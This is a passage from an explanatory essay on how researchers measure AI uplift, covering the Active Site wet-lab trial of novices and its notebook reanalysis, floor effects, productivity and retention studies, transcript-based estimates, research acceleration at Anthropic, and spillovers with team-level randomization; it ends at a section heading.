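Models also look better at biology on some benchmarks than on others. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision point and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria, although both are much newer than o3. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints improved their choices, which suggests that they had the knowledge but didn't apply it. An expert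 user could supply such a hint but a novice probably couldn't, so the same score may imply different amounts of uplift for different users. The criteria also reflect what each laboratory decided, which may not have been the only good choice.

Some newer benchmarks are designed to resemble laboratory work more closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments. Older benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, and may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images common in everyday work. Using raw data makes the questions more realistic, but the benchmark still tests the model alone.

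### The Active Site trial

Active Site's trial directly tested the link between benchmarks and laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone in four-hour sessions for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. They blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including AI summaries in search results, and only 4 people in that group reported using AI.

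Participants received five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Each task had a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. Participants had an equipped laboratory and could try as often as they liked. Staff who didn't know which group each participant was in measured the results with instruments. The pre-registered primary outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

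Four people with LLMs and five without them achieved this. The success rates by task come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the intervals from the paper:

| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
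| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to +9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | +6.3 (−5.2 to +17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | +4.2 (−8.6 to +16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% | +3.8 (−5.6 to +13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

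Every interval is consistent with no effect. The evidence of a benefit is strongest for growing cells, which the LLM group also did about six days sooner on average (95% interval 1 to 11 days). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference in success rates rises to 17 points (interval 1 to 32), but this isn't an intention-to-treat analysis, so the two groups may no longer be alike.

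Because so few people succeeded, the researchers later fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They assumed that LLMs' effects on the tasks were similar but not identical, so each estimate draws partly on the others, and they allowed for some people being better at every task. For the core tasks, they estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the model's assumptions are right, the true value has a 95% chance of lying in that interval. For a typical task of this kind, including tasks that weren't in the trial, the estimate is 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62).

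A modest benefit is therefore more likely than not, and a very large one is unlikely. The 4.16-fold improvement on computer tasks is well above the upper limit of 2.62 for a typical laboratory task, but the two studies used different people and tasks, so this isn't a clean comparison. Ratios also depend on the starting point. Because 55% of the controls grew cells, no assistant could have improved that rate more than 1.8-fold. The estimate for a typical task is also less certain than its interval suggests, because five tasks provide little information about how much AI's effect varies between tasks.

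The result surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. Virologists overestimated the success rates most, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

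The primary outcome is also a surrogate, since the real concern is people deliberately or accidentally causing epidemics. Such events are too rare for anyone to check Prentice's criteria, so researchers have to rely on judgement. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the controls succeeded, a fivefold uplift. The median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. These estimates show how informed people interpret the surrogate, but their interpretation may be wrong.

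### How an all-or-nothing outcome hides partial effects

Medical researchers often combine several events into one composite endpoint, such as "death, stroke or heart attack". A patient who has any of the events counts, so the composite occurs more often than each event alone and the trial can be smaller. Active Site's primary outcome instead required participants to succeed at all three tasks, which made success rarer.

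Suppose the analysts in the invented trial have to pass three stages, and passing one doesn't affect the chance of passing another:

| Stage | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |
| All three | 6% | 9.6% |

The assistant helps a great deal at stage 1, but hardly anyone gets past stage 3 with or without it. A trial would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at stage 1, and about 870 to detect the difference in the final outcome. Psychologists call this a floor effect. When a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails, people who came close get the same score as people who never started.

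Active Site had planned for 19% of controls and 40% of LLM users to complete the core tasks. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If two more people in the LLM group had succeeded, the ratio of that group's success rate to the control group's would have changed from 0.79 to 1.18.

Active Site explains the low completion rate as the product of the success rates for the three tasks. But multiplying the controls' rates gives about 1%, while nearly 7% of controls completed all three tasks. The product is too low because people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at another, and because participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus.

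The trial also recorded how far people got. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people had to complete the early steps to reach the later ones, so a lead at the start of a task carries over. A model that accounts for the order of the steps gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that LLMs helped people get further. On the partial goals registered in advance, the LLM group did better in three of the four tasks and about the same in the other, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

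Some of these steps are poor surrogates too. In the DNA task, one step was to request materials, whether or not they were the right ones. The LLM group made its first requests sooner than the control group but requested the correct materials at a similar rate, so counting requests alone would have overstated how much the LLM helped.

How much partial progress matters depends on whether people can get past the final barrier. If someone with more time or money could, an assistant that brings more people to that point increases the risk. If hardly anyone could, the end result is a better measure of the risk. Researchers who report both partial progress and the end result don't have to decide in advance which case applies.

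Researchers can also choose tasks by difficulty. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends tasks that few or no controls can complete, because AI can't help much with tasks people can already do. Such tasks also allow smaller trials, since detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5% to 25% takes about half as many people as detecting a rise from 40% to 60%. But this works only if AI users do reach 25%, and in Active Site's trial few people in either group succeeded. A pilot that includes some people with AI would give early warning that a task is too hard even for them.

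Graded outcomes avoid much of the problem. In METR's pilot with Fable 5, the outcome was how fast participants could make a script run, so even a small improvement counted. Few laboratory tasks have such a convenient scale.

### Reanalysing the trial from notebooks

Some people thought the Active Site result confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough.

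The original data on the DNA task seemed to show that a lack of tacit knowledge was the main obstacle. Sixty of the 77 people in the LLM group requested materials, and the trial's coding counted 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so the other 44 seemed to have had what they needed and failed at the hands-on work.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the data with colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They noticed that many participants had requested several materials, including the correct ones. Such a request counted as correct but didn't show that the person knew which materials to use, so the team checked the participants' laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their final attempt.

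| People in the LLM group | Original coding | From the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had (originally) or used (notebooks) the correct materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | Not part of this count | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who could have succeeded | 21% | 41% |

Of the 60 participants who requested materials, 31 failed before their manual skill could make a difference. In the chat transcripts, the LLMs often gave wrong advice, so bad advice explains some of the failures that people had attributed to poor manual skill.

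Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate at the hands-on step could be "as high as 41%". This is an upper estimate because the people who chose correctly may have been more able or more careful than the others. If the other 31 had also chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12, or 32% of the group. If those 31 were less skilled at the bench, fewer would have succeeded. Of the 29 who got everything right beforehand, 17 still failed, so practical skill remains part of the explanation.

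The reanalysis concerns why LLM users failed and doesn't change the randomized result, in which 12 of 77 people in the LLM group succeeded, compared with 14 of 76 controls. To find out whether LLMs made wrong choices more or less common, researchers would have to compare both groups' notebooks. The recoding does cast doubt on one of the 22 steps, requesting the correct materials, because a request could count as correct without showing understanding.

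The new explanation matters for forecasts because better models can stop giving wrong advice, though they may do little about a shortage of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift.

That is a reasonable prediction, but the test of newer models is another surrogate, because no novices have used the models' advice in the lab. It is a better surrogate than most benchmarks because its questions come from points where real novices got stuck.

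Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more generally in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience offers weak protection, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial supports part of this argument, because over half the controls learned to grow cells without a teacher or an LLM. But few people in either group completed the whole sequence, even with an equipped laboratory. A real attacker might have more time than the trial's eight weeks, but would also have to obtain equipment and materials.

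### Description instead of hypothesis tests

The reanalysis depended on notebooks and transcripts, which supports the case in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* for detailed description over hypothesis tests. The paper argues that formal tests don't make sense here because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and outcomes are too hard to measure. It recommends instead that researchers record what people do at each stage, including the number and type of mistakes, and give observations of how they use the AI as much weight as the numbers.

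The paper's own trial was too small to establish much. Ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a particular protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed the work. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The researchers found the protein in three final samples from the ChatGPT group and two from the control group. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −32 to +60.

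Descriptions of how participants used the models were more useful than a pass rate, because they revealed problems that a pass rate would have missed. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could process video and audio, the model often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Participants also found the video and audio distracting and mostly relied on text. Some participants using o1 complained that its long answers slowed them down. Knowing about such problems can help developers improve an assistant or decide which requests to restrict.

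Observation alone can't show that the AI changed the result. Suppose observers see four of five ChatGPT users follow a wrong instruction. People in the control group may follow wrong instructions from videos just as often. To learn whether the AI increased mistakes, researchers have to count them in both groups and allow for chance, which requires the statistics that the paper proposes dropping. Large differences between people make an average less informative, but they are a reason to recruit more people and still estimate the margin of error.

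Describing a small group's results also can't establish that a model is safe, because the group may not include the rare person who would succeed. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests testing at least 100 people with AI if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, to detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. But 100 people would have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such success (1 − 0.99^100). Raising that to 95% takes about 300 people. Even then, one success wouldn't show that the AI had caused it, and testing 100 people once each is different from testing one person who learns from 100 failures.

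The paper is more persuasive about dividing tasks into independent segments. If someone fails at one segment, the researchers let them start the next anyway, for example by giving them a prepared sample. Everyone then attempts every segment, so the floor effect shrinks and each comparison is still between randomly assigned groups. In Active Site's trial, by contrast, nobody could try to produce a virus without first growing cells. But with segments, researchers no longer see whether anyone can complete the whole process, and they can't reliably work it out by multiplying the segments' success rates.

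In the Los Alamos study, an expert also gave hints to people who were stuck. The hints produced more observations of later stages, but the study no longer measured what people could do with only a chatbot or the internet. Giving people prepared samples instead would have let them continue to the later stages without teaching them anything.

### Using trials to check benchmarks

Laboratory trials are too slow to run for every new model, so benchmarks will remain the usual surrogate. Both the Los Alamos team and Righetti want to use occasional trials to make benchmarks more reliable. The Los Alamos team would run large studies to find out exactly where AI helps people, then build a benchmark that tests those points and that developers can run on every model. Righetti proposes trials every six months to check whether benchmark results still correspond to real uplift.

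The cost of trials is not prohibitive. Active Site's cost $1.9 million, which falls between Righetti's figures of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. The larger difficulty is that trials provide few comparisons of benchmark scores with uplift. If each trial tests one model, two trials a year provide only ten comparisons in five years, and benchmarks often become too easy for new models within months. Testing an older and a newer model in the same trial would help, because researchers could see whether the model with the higher score also helps its users more in the lab.

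## Time saved, new kinds of work and retained skill

Most studies of ordinary work measure how long a task takes. Productivity is output per hour, so halving the time for the same output doubles productivity. Time is also easy to record and means the same thing for very different tasks. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which programmers with GitHub Copilot wrote a web server in 55.8% less time than those without it, which made them 1 / (1 − 0.558) ≈ 2.3 times as fast.

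The calculation assumes that people do one task at a time, and that without AI they would do the same tasks to the same standard. LLMs make all three assumptions doubtful.

### Several agents and uneven quality

Suppose a developer needs an hour for each of three tasks. With three coding agents working in parallel, each task takes 90 minutes from start to finish, but all three are done in that time. The developer's output per hour doubles even though each task takes 50% longer.

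METR's early-2025 trial had developers work on one task at a time. After analyzing its own staff's work with Claude Code, METR (2026) suggested that this design may understate what AI can do. The staff member with the largest estimated time savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

It would help to count only the minutes a developer spends paying attention to a task, but people find those minutes hard to report when they switch between agents. It is simpler to count everything a developer finishes in a day or week. Researchers would then have to randomly assign whole days or weeks, rather than single tasks, to be done with or without AI, which gives them far fewer units to compare.

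Quality can also change. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automated tests. Suppose AI cuts a task from 60 minutes to 30, but half the results need another 40 minutes of repairs after the clock stops. The task then takes 50 minutes on average, so the true saving is 17% instead of the measured 50%.

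### Old tasks, new tasks and value

The hardest problem is that people choose different tasks once they have AI. Economists faced the same problem when measuring the cost of living. If coffee halves in price and tea doesn't, people switch from tea to coffee. The old basket of goods, mostly tea, has become only slightly cheaper, but the new basket, mostly coffee, costs little more than half what it used to. A Laspeyres index uses the old basket, and a Paasche index uses the new one.

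In a note from May 2026, METR (2026) applies this idea to AI by treating the time a task takes as its price. It separates three measures:

- *Uplift on old tasks* is the time that people's pre-AI tasks took without AI, divided by the time the same tasks would take with it.
- *Uplift on new tasks* is the time that people's present tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
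- *Uplift in value* is the value of what people produce with AI, divided by the value of what they produced in the same hours without it.

Suppose AI makes task A twice as fast and task B ten times as fast. A worker with a 45-hour week used to do mostly A and now does mostly B:

| | Hours per task without AI | Hours per task with AI | Weekly tasks before AI | Weekly tasks with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
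| Task A | 1 | 0.5 | 36 | 40 |
| Task B | 1 | 0.1 | 9 | 250 |

uplift on old tasks = 45 / (36 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.1) = 45 / 18.9 ≈ 2.4

uplift on new tasks = (40 × 1 + 250 × 1) / 45 = 290 / 45 ≈ 6.4

The gain in value lies between these figures. With AI, the worker could have kept the old mix and done 2.4 times as much of each task. They chose a different mix, so it must be worth at least that much to them. Before AI, they could have done the new mix on a smaller scale, with about 6 of task A and 39 of task B each week. They chose 36 and 9 instead, so the old week was worth at least 1/6.4 as much as the new one. The value of a week's work therefore rose to at most 6.4 times its old level.

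The exact figure depends on how well one task substitutes for the other. If the value of a week's work is (2√A + √B)², the mixes in the table are the best available, and value rises from 225 to 810, a factor of 3.6.

The two limits are close together when AI only slightly changes how long tasks take relative to each other. In one of METR's examples, an engineer divides the day equally between documents and code changes. If AI doubles the speed of coding alone, the uplift is 33% on old tasks and 50% on new ones. If a code change instead took five times as long as a document without AI, and the same time with it, the uplift would be 67% on old tasks and 200% on new ones, and the value of the work would rise by 124%.

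*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the general result, building on work by the economist Alexander Konüs in the 1920s. The proof assumes that doubling all of a person's output doubles its value, and that people divide their time in the best way. The second assumption is doubtful for AI, because people choose tasks according to how much they *think* AI helps. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. People may also use AI to learn how it works, or because they find working with it more enjoyable. METR acknowledges that such choices could make the uplift on new tasks smaller than on old ones.

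The uplift on new tasks is most misleading for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Either Cunningham or Whitfill (they don't say which) began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken months, so the time saved looks enormous. But he had built almost none before, even when earlier AI tools had reduced the time needed, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much to him.

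A trial with fixed tasks doesn't reflect the mix of tasks people did before AI or the mix they do with it, unless the researchers deliberately copy one of them. The developers in METR's studies supplied their own tasks, but they chose them when AI already existed, and in the late-2025 study they held back some of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. An employer should ask which mix a study's tasks came from before applying its speed-up to a whole job.

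### Tasks beyond people's training

Uplift can't be calculated for tasks that people couldn't have done without AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. The most common theme was doing familiar work faster (45%), followed by work previously beyond their reach (36.9%) and new kinds of work, such as building and directing AI agents (12.4%). The question invited answers about new work, so these figures don't show how developers divide their time.

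Researchers can measure success instead of time. Brosch and colleagues did so in their trial with German IT apprentices in their final year at 12 vocational schools. Everyone first did a baseline task under the same conditions. Then, with either ChatGPT or no internet, they did one task from the national curriculum and two from the work of junior software or network engineers. Teachers reviewed the tasks to check that the two engineering tasks went beyond the apprentices' training.

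ChatGPT raised scores on those two tasks by 26 to 31 percentage points. The gain was larger on the curriculum task, at up to 44 points, perhaps because apprentices could combine ChatGPT's help with what they already knew. Part of the effect came from apprentices attempting work they would otherwise have left blank. Across all the tasks, scores roughly doubled.

The comparison without internet matches the conditions of the apprentices' official exams, so it is suitable for measuring what AI adds to certified skills. At work the apprentices could have searched the web, and the uplift from AI over web search would probably be smaller. The trial shows better answers to set tasks, but it is weaker evidence that an apprentice could hold an engineer's job.

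### Performance with a tool and learning that lasts

A student who solves ten equations with a calculator has performed well but may have learned nothing. Education researchers therefore distinguish performance during practice from learning, which they test later and without the aid. In a retention test, people repeat what they practised, and in a transfer test, they apply it to something new.

Uplift studies can add such a test after the main task. Its estimand is different, because it measures the effect of *having had* AI on what people can do without it. This effect matters to an employer whose staff must catch an AI's mistakes. It can also matter in a study of misuse, because attackers keep what they have learned even if the provider closes their account halfway through.

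*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial for Anthropic in which 52 developers learned Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. None had used it before. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions, and half worked without AI. Both groups had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

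The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.010), with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. That is a gap of 15 percentage points, but the paper gives it as 17%, and Anthropic's summary reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them more.

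AI didn't clearly save time either. Developers took about 23 minutes on average with it and 25 without (p = 0.391), and some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The averages probably understate the saving, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

The effect on time also depended on task design. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster because people without AI struggled with ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin wanted to measure how well people learned Trio, so they added syntax hints for the main trial. The hints removed a difficulty that AI would have helped with.

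Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who handed all the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and averaged 65%, about the same as the people without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may already have been better learners. A trial could test whether the approach itself matters by randomly assigning some people to an assistant that explains but doesn't write code.

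Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, tested consultants at the Boston Consulting Group on data science, which most of them had never done. The paper analyses 573 consultants, of whom 487 submitted work. The treatment group got GPT-4 and 20 minutes of training in it. The control group got 20 minutes of training in Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and similar public resources. Each consultant then did two of three 90-minute tasks, which the researchers designed so that ChatGPT couldn't solve them alone.

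In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, people using ChatGPT scored higher than the control group by 49 percentage points in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction, on a scale set by the performance of professional data scientists. When both groups later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the treatment group did no better than the control group. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it. The ChatGPT users were also worse at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve, a skill they would need to use it safely.

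The German apprentices, by contrast, showed no loss. They answered four comprehension questions without AI after each task, and on several tasks those who had used ChatGPT did better. The results likely differ in part because the control groups had different materials to learn from. In those groups, the consultants had websites and training, the developers had instructions and examples written to teach Trio, and the apprentices had no internet. Apprentices who gave up on a task may have learned little from it.

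All three trials tested people almost immediately, so none measured learning that lasts for weeks. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* (2026) reports a longer trial that came closer to measuring this, in which some patent attorneys used AI for three months. AI improved the quality of their work, but its effect on their own skill depended on seniority. Senior lawyers who had used AI showed better judgement afterwards than senior lawyers who hadn't. Junior lawyers showed no gain on average, but their scores were more spread out, with more strong and more weak ones.

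AI outages can let researchers test skill retention without running an experiment. Brosch and colleagues cite a study of customer support agents who kept their productivity gains during outages. In that job, at least, people seem to have learned from the AI's suggestions.

A retention test is useful only if people take it without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, about 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and clearer warnings lowered this only to 25%. They then switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording and found no cheating. Supervised exams solve the same problem on a larger scale. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) linked the practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers to in-person contests that prohibit AI. The results are consistent with the contests selecting people who use AI to improve their practice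 over those who use it as a substitute for practice, even when both groups produce the same work with AI.

### Transcripts in place of experiments

Experiments are expensive, and some people now refuse to work without AI, so researchers have turned to records that AI tools produce anyway. METR's analysis of its own staff used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven people generated in January 2026. It calculated

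time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

METR measured the time spent with AI by counting every ten-minute window in which a person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several agents were running. It estimated the time without AI by giving an LLM a summary of each transcript and asking how long an experienced engineer would have taken to produce the successful parts. The resulting time-savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

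The transcripts contain no information about anyone working without AI, so the entire comparison comes from the LLM's estimate. METR checked it against 34 human estimates. The LLM's figures were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually higher. The human estimates are also guesses, and most came from people judging their own work.

Even perfect estimates would give the uplift only on the new tasks for which people used AI. One staff member reviewed eight code changes. The equivalent of 3.5 of them, about 47% of the estimated time, was work the person wouldn't have done without AI. If the factor for all eight changes together were 4 and the extra changes were worth nothing, the useful gain would be 4 × 0.53 ≈ 2.1. Time spent working without AI lowers the overall gain further. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes four times as fast for half the day and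 spends the other half in meetings, which makes the whole day only 2.5 times as productive.

METR therefore treats its figures as a soft upper bound. They can show whether people save a little time or a lot on AI-assisted tasks, but not how much AI adds to their output. The best check, which METR also suggests, would be to collect transcripts during a randomized trial and compare the results of the two methods.

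Estimates for the whole economy need further assumptions. METR discusses one by Tamkin and McCrory, who combined the share of tasks for which people regularly use Claude (about 11%, weighted by wages) with the reduction in time per request (80%). This gave a productivity gain of 0.11 × ln(5), or roughly 17%. Their task list dates from before AI, which should make the estimate too low. But they also assume that the fivefold speed-up on requests sent to Claude applies to every task in the same category, which would make the estimate too high if, for example, translators give Claude the easy paragraphs and do the longer, harder contracts themselves.

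Logs are more reliable for showing that work has changed. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. It also compared tasks with freelance job postings and estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25%. A posting shows that some client would pay for such work, but the person using Claude Code might not have paid for it.

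Counting output has a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from this that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' total output. In a simple model where coding takes a fixed third of a researcher's effort, output would double (8^(1/3) = 2). Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good, and as concise, as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Agents can easily write long code and extra tools, so the eightfold rise may include many Cadillac tasks.

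### Research acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI had sped up an entire company's research. The evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores of unreleased models. The main result, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

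This compares Anthropic with its own past, so it assumes that progress would otherwise have continued at the old rate. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny reports that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

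METR also needs a second counterfactual, the pace of progress without AI, to separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.18. AI would then have multiplied the speed of progress by 1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) didn't cause the acceleration.

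Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and that a company has good reason to buy more when AI makes its researchers more productive. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its compute, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have multiplied it by only 1.46. Allowing for the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. At exactly 50%, the multiplier in the previous calculation would fall from 1.6 to 1.3.

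Part of this disagreement is about which effect to estimate. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then a world without AI would also have had less compute, and the full effect of AI includes both the direct help to researchers and the gains from the extra compute. The smaller share is the right one for predicting what would happen if a regulator limited compute for experiments but let researchers keep their AI tools.

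Outsiders can't determine how large either effect is, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also concerns progress on well-specified tasks, and benchmark scores can rise twice as fast without the models' usefulness doing so.

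## Effects that spread between people, and staged rollouts

In the invented trial, the stable-treatment assumption fails if analysts with the assistant share prompts, templates or methods with colleagues in the control group. Suppose this raises the control group's pass rate from 40% to 44%, while 52% of the treatment group pass. The measured gain is 8 percentage points, although the assistant raised its users' pass rate by 12. This effect on the controls is called a spillover. Monitoring which websites the controls visit won't detect it, because they aren't using AI themselves.

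Spillovers can also make AI look more useful than it is. If AI lets some customer support agents clear the simple requests quickly, the control group may get more of the difficult ones, which worsens its results and widens the gap between the groups.

### Randomizing groups instead of people

Vaccine researchers have the same problem, because vaccinated people are less likely to infect their neighbours. In a trial in Kolkata, researchers randomly assigned 80 small areas to a typhoid vaccine or a hepatitis A vaccine. In the typhoid vaccine areas, typhoid was 61% less common among vaccinated people and 44% less common among unvaccinated people than in the same groups in the other areas. If the researchers had randomized individuals within each area, the vaccine would have looked less effective, because it would have partly protected the comparison group too.

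The economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer applied the same idea to intestinal worms, which children pass on through contaminated soil. They compared 75 Kenyan primary schools that began treatment in different years, and reported in 2004 that treatment cut absence by about a quarter. Untreated pupils in the treated schools benefited too. Miguel and Kremer also reported benefits in neighbouring schools, but a 2015 reanalysis found coding errors, and correcting them greatly weakened that result. Randomizing groups works well only when most of the spillover stays within them.

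*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives similar advice: researchers should choose the unit they randomize according to how effects spread. For the analysts, that could mean assigning 10 whole teams of 20. The cost is lost precision. Members of a team share a manager and clients, so their results tend to be alike, and each extra member adds less information than a stranger would. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

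design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the size of each group and r is how similar results are within groups, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' results) to 1 (identical). With m = 20 and r = 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the 200 analysts provide about as much information as 103 independent analysts would. The standard error rises from 7 points to nearly 10. With only five teams in each condition, researchers also need a larger multiplier than 1.96, so the 95% interval runs from about −11 to +35 points.

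Enlarging the teams hardly helps. With r = 0.05, ten teams can never count as more than 10 / 0.05 = 200 people, however many members they have. More, smaller teams are much better. For example, 200 analysts in 40 teams of five count as 167.

Randomizing teams isn't always worth the loss of precision. If spillovers bias an individually randomized trial by 4 points, its typical error from bias and chance together is about 8 points with 200 analysts, compared with 10 for the team-based trial. With 2,000 analysts in 100 teams, the typical error is 4.6 points for the individually randomized trial and 3.1 for the team-based trial, which is clearly better.

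Paskov and colleagues report that recruiting participants from many places is a cheaper option. If each analyst comes from a different firm, nobody has a colleague in the other group. But such a trial can't show what happens when a whole team has AI, which is what an employer usually wants to know.

To measure the spillover itself, researchers can randomize twice. They first decide by chance what share of each team gets the assistant, then which members get it. The results might look like this:

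| Share of the team with access | Pass rate with the assistant | Pass rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 40% |
| Half | 52% | 44% |
| Everyone | 55% | – |

In the half-and-half teams, people with access score 8 points higher than colleagues without it, but those colleagues also gain 4 points from the others' access. Giving the whole team access adds 15 points.

### Looking for spillovers from LLMs

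Few LLM studies have measured spillovers. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), which describes a healthcare experiment, tested whether patients who use a chatbot change how their doctor treats other patients. Among patients without the chatbot, it compared those whose doctors also saw chatbot users with those whose doctors didn't. The chatbot's effects seemed to come mainly from patients' own use, not from lasting changes in what doctors did.

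Researchers can also exclude the controls who are most likely to have benefited from other people's AI use. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares academics who used AI to write with academics who didn't. The analysis first excluded comparison academics who had been connected to a future AI-assisted writer before AI writing began, and estimated that AI use raised productivity by 81% in 2025. Excluding those connected to such a writer at any time raised the estimate to 88%. We would expect this increase if co-authors pass on some of the benefit, but academics without these connections may differ in other ways. The paper includes the caveat that this check doesn't set an upper limit on the spillover. The academics also chose whether to use AI, so the estimates may partly reflect differences between those who did and those who didn't.

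### Starting groups in random order

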